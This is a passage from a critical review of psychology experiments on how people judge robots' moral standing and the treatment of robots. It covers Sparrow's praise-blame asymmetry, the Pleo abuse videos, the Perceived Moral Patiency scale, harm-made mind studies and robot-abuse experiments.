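| 1 | Paul dislikes his robot's suggestions, knocks it over and kicks it out into the rain | 3.1 |
| 3 | Emma blames a robot for her own mistake at work | 4.6 |
| 5 | Eva looks at her laptop while a robot colleague presents their project | 5.4 |
| 7 | Grace finds a bug that would help her beat a robot at chess for $100,000, and tells the robot | 8.0 |
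| 10 | Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm | 7.9 |

The worst conduct scored 2.4 points below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, and the best scored 2.4 points above it. Sparrow's view would not lead one to expect this balance. But the scores stop rising at level 7, while they keep falling all the way down to level 1. Participants may have had little more praise to give, or they may have thought Zoe reckless. Wang and colleagues suggest that risking one's life for an inanimate object may be reckless.

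In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues plotted the character scores against the participants' own ratings of permissibility and compared several types of curve. A cubic curve fitted best, accounting for 49.5% to 54.5% of the variation, depending on the virtue, compared with 42.6% to 48.9% for a straight line. They classed the cubic as symmetrical and concluded that they had not confirmed Sparrow's hypothesis.

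A cubic curve can't by itself show that praise and blame balance. Every cubic, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³, is symmetrical about the point where its bend changes direction, at *x* = −*c*/(3*d*). Praise and blame balance only if that point lies at neutral conduct and neutral character, and Wang and colleagues don't test whether it does. The quadratic curve provides better evidence because it can bend in only one direction and so could show blame rising faster than praise. It improved on the straight line by half a percentage point at most, which counts against a strong asymmetry.

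Both results depend on the permissibility ratings, which were unreliable. Participants answered three questions about whether the conduct was permissible, whether it was right, and how much blame or praise it deserved. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers agree, was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Either the three questions measured different things or some participants misread the scale. Measurement error this large can flatten a curve and hide a bend in it.

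Another difficulty is that many of the stories involve more than the treatment of a robot. In one, Sam removes a robot's safety limits and a worker is injured. In another, Paul shuts a lift door on a robot pushing a baby in a pram. Readers may have condemned the harm to people rather than the treatment of the robot. Some of the robots cry or express gratitude, which encourages readers to imagine that they have feelings, but Sparrow's argument concerns robots that have none. None of the 40 stories is about someone patting a robot dog. The character statements don't measure kindness very directly, since several are about setting goals or overcoming problems.

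A better survey could show how many people share Sparrow's intuitions, but not whether they are right. The number would matter to Sparrow, because he addresses his paper mainly to readers who share those intuitions. But he holds that people *should* withhold praise from kindness to robots, so if a survey found them praising it, he could reply that they had forgotten what a robot is. If the survey found the opposite, Coeckelbergh could also reply that the respondents were wrong, since he has already argued that people who condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue ought to change.

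## Experiments on how people judge the moral status of robots

In the test of Sparrow's asymmetry, people judged someone who treats a robot well or badly. Other experiments examine how people see the robot itself. Some measure feelings, some judgements and some behaviour. A nurse who watches the grandchild kick the medicine robot may flinch, think that he has wronged the robot, or step in to stop him. One reaction doesn't imply the others, since a nurse who regards the robot as an appliance may still flinch at the noise, and may stop the child only to avoid the cost of a repair.

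### The tortured dinosaur

For *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people two short videos of Pleo, a small robot dinosaur made by Ugobe. In the friendly video, as The Verge described it, a hand strokes the robot's neck and body while the robot purrs and wags its tail. In the torture video, the same hand abuses the robot, which cries and chokes. Forty volunteers took part, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*.

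Every participant watched both videos, so the researchers could compare each person's two reactions. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so tracks arousal. They also asked participants how they felt and what they thought of the videos and the robot. Arousal was higher during the torture video. Afterwards participants reported fewer positive feelings and more negative ones, and expressed concern for the robot. Other researchers later showed 62 people Pleo being treated kindly or tortured, and found that both facial expressions and reported feelings differed.

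Some of the original participants had spent ten minutes with a real Pleo beforehand, while the others had never seen one. This made no detectable difference, but with only forty people across the two groups, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large effect. Ten minutes is also short compared with the months a care-home resident might spend with a robot.

The experiment measured feelings, which people can have without believing that anyone has wronged the robot. A choking sound is unpleasant whatever makes it, and some viewers may have been disturbed mainly by the person whose hand they saw. The concern that participants expressed is better evidence than their sweating, because it was concern for the robot, but people also feel concern for film characters they know are invented, and even cry over them. A calm reaction would not show that a viewer denied the robot moral status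 either, since a vet can operate on a dog without distress and still be sure that the dog matters.

Scientific American described a second experiment in which people watched someone torture or coddle a human dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box. Brain scans suggested that viewers felt more concern for the abused human than for the abused robot. Reactions to the box can show whether people respond to rough handling of any object, but the box can't cry, so a stronger reaction to the robot could still come from its sounds.

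### A scale for perceived moral patiency

Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, laid the groundwork for a questionnaire on people's beliefs about a robot's moral status, which none of the word pairs in the Godspeed questionnaire covers. Banks separated three things that discussions of moral patiency often mix: whether a robot has the properties that would let it be a moral patient, whether people ought to treat it as one, and the degree to which people see it as one, rightly or wrongly. Banks studied the third, perceived moral patiency.

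Banks surveyed 442 US residents, each of whom watched a video of one of three robots. One was humanlike, with a face projected onto its head. Another was spiderlike, with six legs, and the third was a one-eyed machine that stayed in one place. All three gave the same introduction in the same female voice. Participants then described how people might treat such a robot morally or immorally.

Banks divided the request into six themes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several distinct intuitions. The themes were care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, and each participant wrote about three of them. Some participants imagined people affirming a robot's personhood or even worshipping it as a god, and others imagined people damaging its body or corrupting its information. Even the stories of good treatment were partly utilitarian. Banks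 concluded that a robot's perceived standing may depend on whether people maintain or blur the line between humans and machines.

These stories are better evidence of what people can imagine than of what they believe. Banks advertised the survey as about "how robots might experience the world", which suggests that robots have experiences. Participants also had to describe someone wronging a robot, even if they thought that was impossible.

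Banks and Nicholas Bowman published their questionnaire in the journal in 2023. They defined moral patiency as "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration", and the questionnaire measures how much consideration a participant thinks a particular robot warrants. It has 18 statements, three for each of the six themes, and the statements probably come from the 2021 stories. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, lists them all in its 2024 entry, *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*.

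| Theme | One of the three statements: "This robot should…" |
|---|---|
| Care | "be engaged in conversation" |
| Fairness | "be treated as an equal" |
| Authority | "be obeyed" |
| Loyalty | "have a devoted protector" |
| Purity | "be protected from violent or lewd media" |
| Liberty | "be freed from control by others" |

The catalogue also has 13 checks on how carefully researchers developed each questionnaire. Banks and Bowman had at least ten respondents for every statement they started with. They used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and then tested the grouping. They also tested whether the scale's scores were consistent (reliability) and whether it measures what it should (validity). The scale passed every check except the one that requires the loadings of all the statements. A loading shows how closely a statement belongs to its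 group.

Several of the statements may not be about moral patiency, despite the good procedure. A resident might agree that people should obey the medicine robot because it is usually right about doses. She might want to keep violent videos away from a robot that learns from what it sees, to protect the people around it. Neither answer would mean that she thought anyone could wrong the robot. Agreeing with any of the 18 statements also raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaire statements in general will get a high score.

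The authority statements have a further problem. According to moral typecasting theory, which Banks used in 2021, the more people see one party to a moral event as the agent, the more they see the other as the patient. A robot that gives orders looks like an agent. If the theory is right, people who think a robot should be obeyed may be less inclined to see it as a possible victim, yet their agreement with these statements counts as a sign of moral patiency on the scale.

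The scale's most surprising omission is a statement that hurting or damaging the robot would be wrong. Its three care statements are about considering the robot's opinions, talking to it and helping it achieve its goals. Someone who thought the grandchild had wronged the medicine robot by kicking it, but who didn't want the robot to be free, equal or obeyed, could get a low score. Researchers interested in that person's view can also consider the Moral Concern for Robots scale, published in another journal in 2025.

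The separate themes are still useful because people may grant a robot one kind of consideration and refuse another. Banks cites earlier research in which children thought a robot deserved fair treatment but not necessarily liberty or rights. An average over all 18 statements would not show that distinction.

In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks returned to the stories, this time using 1,395 of them from 465 people, to see whether the robot's shape mattered. Signs of perceived moral patiency were largely the same for all three robots. In other research, people felt more empathy for humanlike robots. These findings could both be true, because people may feel less empathy for a mechanical spider and still be able to describe how someone could mistreat it. The robots also shared a voice, which may have made them seem more alike than they looked, and participants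 had seen them only on video.

### The harm-made mind

In Levy's argument, people first decide whether a robot has a conscious mind and then how they should treat it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner found evidence that people also reason in the other direction. In four experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), participants attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when someone had deliberately harmed them. In a fifth, participants attributed less mind to victims who were plainly conscious, which fits older research on dehumanization, the tendency to see victims as less than human.

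One explanation is that people expect a wrong to have a victim who suffers. When they see a man stab a robot on purpose, it looks wrong to them, so they attribute a mind to the robot. These experiments measured how people judged the victim's mind, and nobody had to harm a real robot.

If the explanation is correct, an observer's impression that a robot feels pain is weak evidence that hurting it is wrong. The observer may have inferred the pain from the apparent wrong, which would make the argument circular. The effect also raises a difficulty for a relational approach like Coeckelbergh's. If a robot's moral standing depended only on how people saw it, abusing it in public could raise its standing. Coeckelbergh could reply that standing depends on how people live with robots over time, rather than on a single impression.

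Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the earlier work twice. Participants again judged a harmed robot to be more capable of feeling pain than an unharmed one. The researchers also tested whether the effect was stronger for robots that detect and simulate emotions, and found no evidence that it was. This is unexpected because a robot that seems to have feelings should be easier to imagine as a victim.

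Their results for mind in general were more complicated, because harm seemed to affect it in two opposite ways. Harm made the robot seem more capable of pain, and participants who saw more capacity for pain also saw more mind. Apart from this, harm was associated with seeing less mind. A statistical method called mediation analysis separates the two:

total effect = *c*′ + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is how much harm raises perceived pain, *b* is how much perceived mind rises with each extra point of perceived pain, and *c*′ is the remaining direct effect of harm on perceived mind. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c*′ is −0.5, the total effect is −0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 0. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that harm had no effect on perceived mind, when it had two opposite effects that cancelled out.

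Wieringa and colleagues take this to mean that people both anthropomorphize and dehumanize the same robot when they see someone harm it. In the original experiments, people had these two reactions to different victims.

The evidence for the two pathways is weaker than the evidence that harm raises perceived pain. The researchers controlled whether the robot came to harm, but they didn't separately control how much pain participants thought it could feel. People who readily see pain in a robot may just be more inclined to see minds in machines. Feeling pain is also a mental capacity, so the two ratings are almost certain to be somewhat related. A stronger test would vary the apparent pain independently of the harm, for example by telling some participants that an engineer had disconnected the robot's damage sensors before the attack.

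### Shaking a real robot

Ratings like these have no consequences for participants. For a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, Wieringa also had some people shake a real robot, which sometimes made pitiful noises and sometimes didn't react. Wieringa told heise online's *Study* that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulated pain.

In one test, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most had no difficulty shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they tended to choose the boring task. The test measured how people behaved towards a robot in the same room when sparing it meant more tedium for them.

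People might stop shaking a whimpering robot just because the noise is unpleasant, as they would turn off a car alarm, so stopping doesn't establish that they thought the robot could be wronged. Testing a robot that made an equally unpleasant noise with no suggestion of pain would help separate the two motives. If people shook that robot freely but spared the whimpering one, the apparent pain would be the more likely reason. Guilt is harder to explain by noise alone, though people can feel guilty about an action that they believe, on reflection, harmed nobody.

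Other evidence also suggests only a weak link between seeing a mind in a robot and treating it well. In one experiment that Banks reviews, people were more verbally aggressive towards a robot when they attributed less mind to it. But later work on robot abuse found that people who explicitly attributed a mind to a robot were no less likely to mistreat it. So the resident who believes the medicine robot gets tired may still mistreat it when it wakes her at six.

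### A robot that fights back

*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) compared how people judged the same abuse when the victim was a robot and when it was a human. Participants watched 16 video clips with different levels of violence and rated how morally acceptable, violent and abusive each action was, and whether the abuser meant harm. The moral ratings for robot and human victims did not differ significantly.

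This result doesn't necessarily mean that people give robots and humans the same moral status. The participants were rating an action, and an action can be wrong for reasons unrelated to its victim's status. Sparrow, for example, condemns a man who beats a robot dog but denies that the dog can be wronged. A participant who agreed with him could rate the abuse of the robot as harshly as the abuse of the human. The absence of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the ratings were equal, since a study can miss a small difference.

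The clips in which the victim fought back are more informative. Participants judged a robot's retaliation as more immoral than a human's, mainly because they saw it as more abusive. People usually allow a victim some right of self-defence, so participants probably didn't think the robot had as much claim to protection as the human. They may have feared a violent robot more than a violent person, or thought that a machine should put up with rough treatment. Either way, people can condemn the abuse of robots without giving robots the rights of a human victim. The study measured judgements, and participants saw the robot only on a screen.

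### Robots on one's own side

People's responses to a robot can also depend on which group they associate it with. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks describes research in which people were less likely to inflict discomfort on robots from their own team than on humans from the other team. Team loyalty explains this more plausibly than a general preference for robots over humans, because people also favour their own team when every member is human. An experiment in which the robot is always on the participant's team could therefore overstate how much people care about robots in general.

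In *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* (2019), stereotypes about how warm and competent a country's people are affected how many human traits participants saw in a robot made there. Participants rated a humanlike robot as less human when it came from a country whose people they considered warm than when it came from one whose people they considered cold.

The researchers had not expected this result. They suggested that people hoped for a pleasant robot from friendly makers and were then let down by the uncanny valley, the discomfort that a nearly human face can cause. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment. The ratings measure how human a robot seems, not whether anyone can wrong it. If seeing human traits in a robot makes people more concerned for it, some of that concern will depend on where the robot is labelled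 as made, which has no bearing on whether it can suffer.
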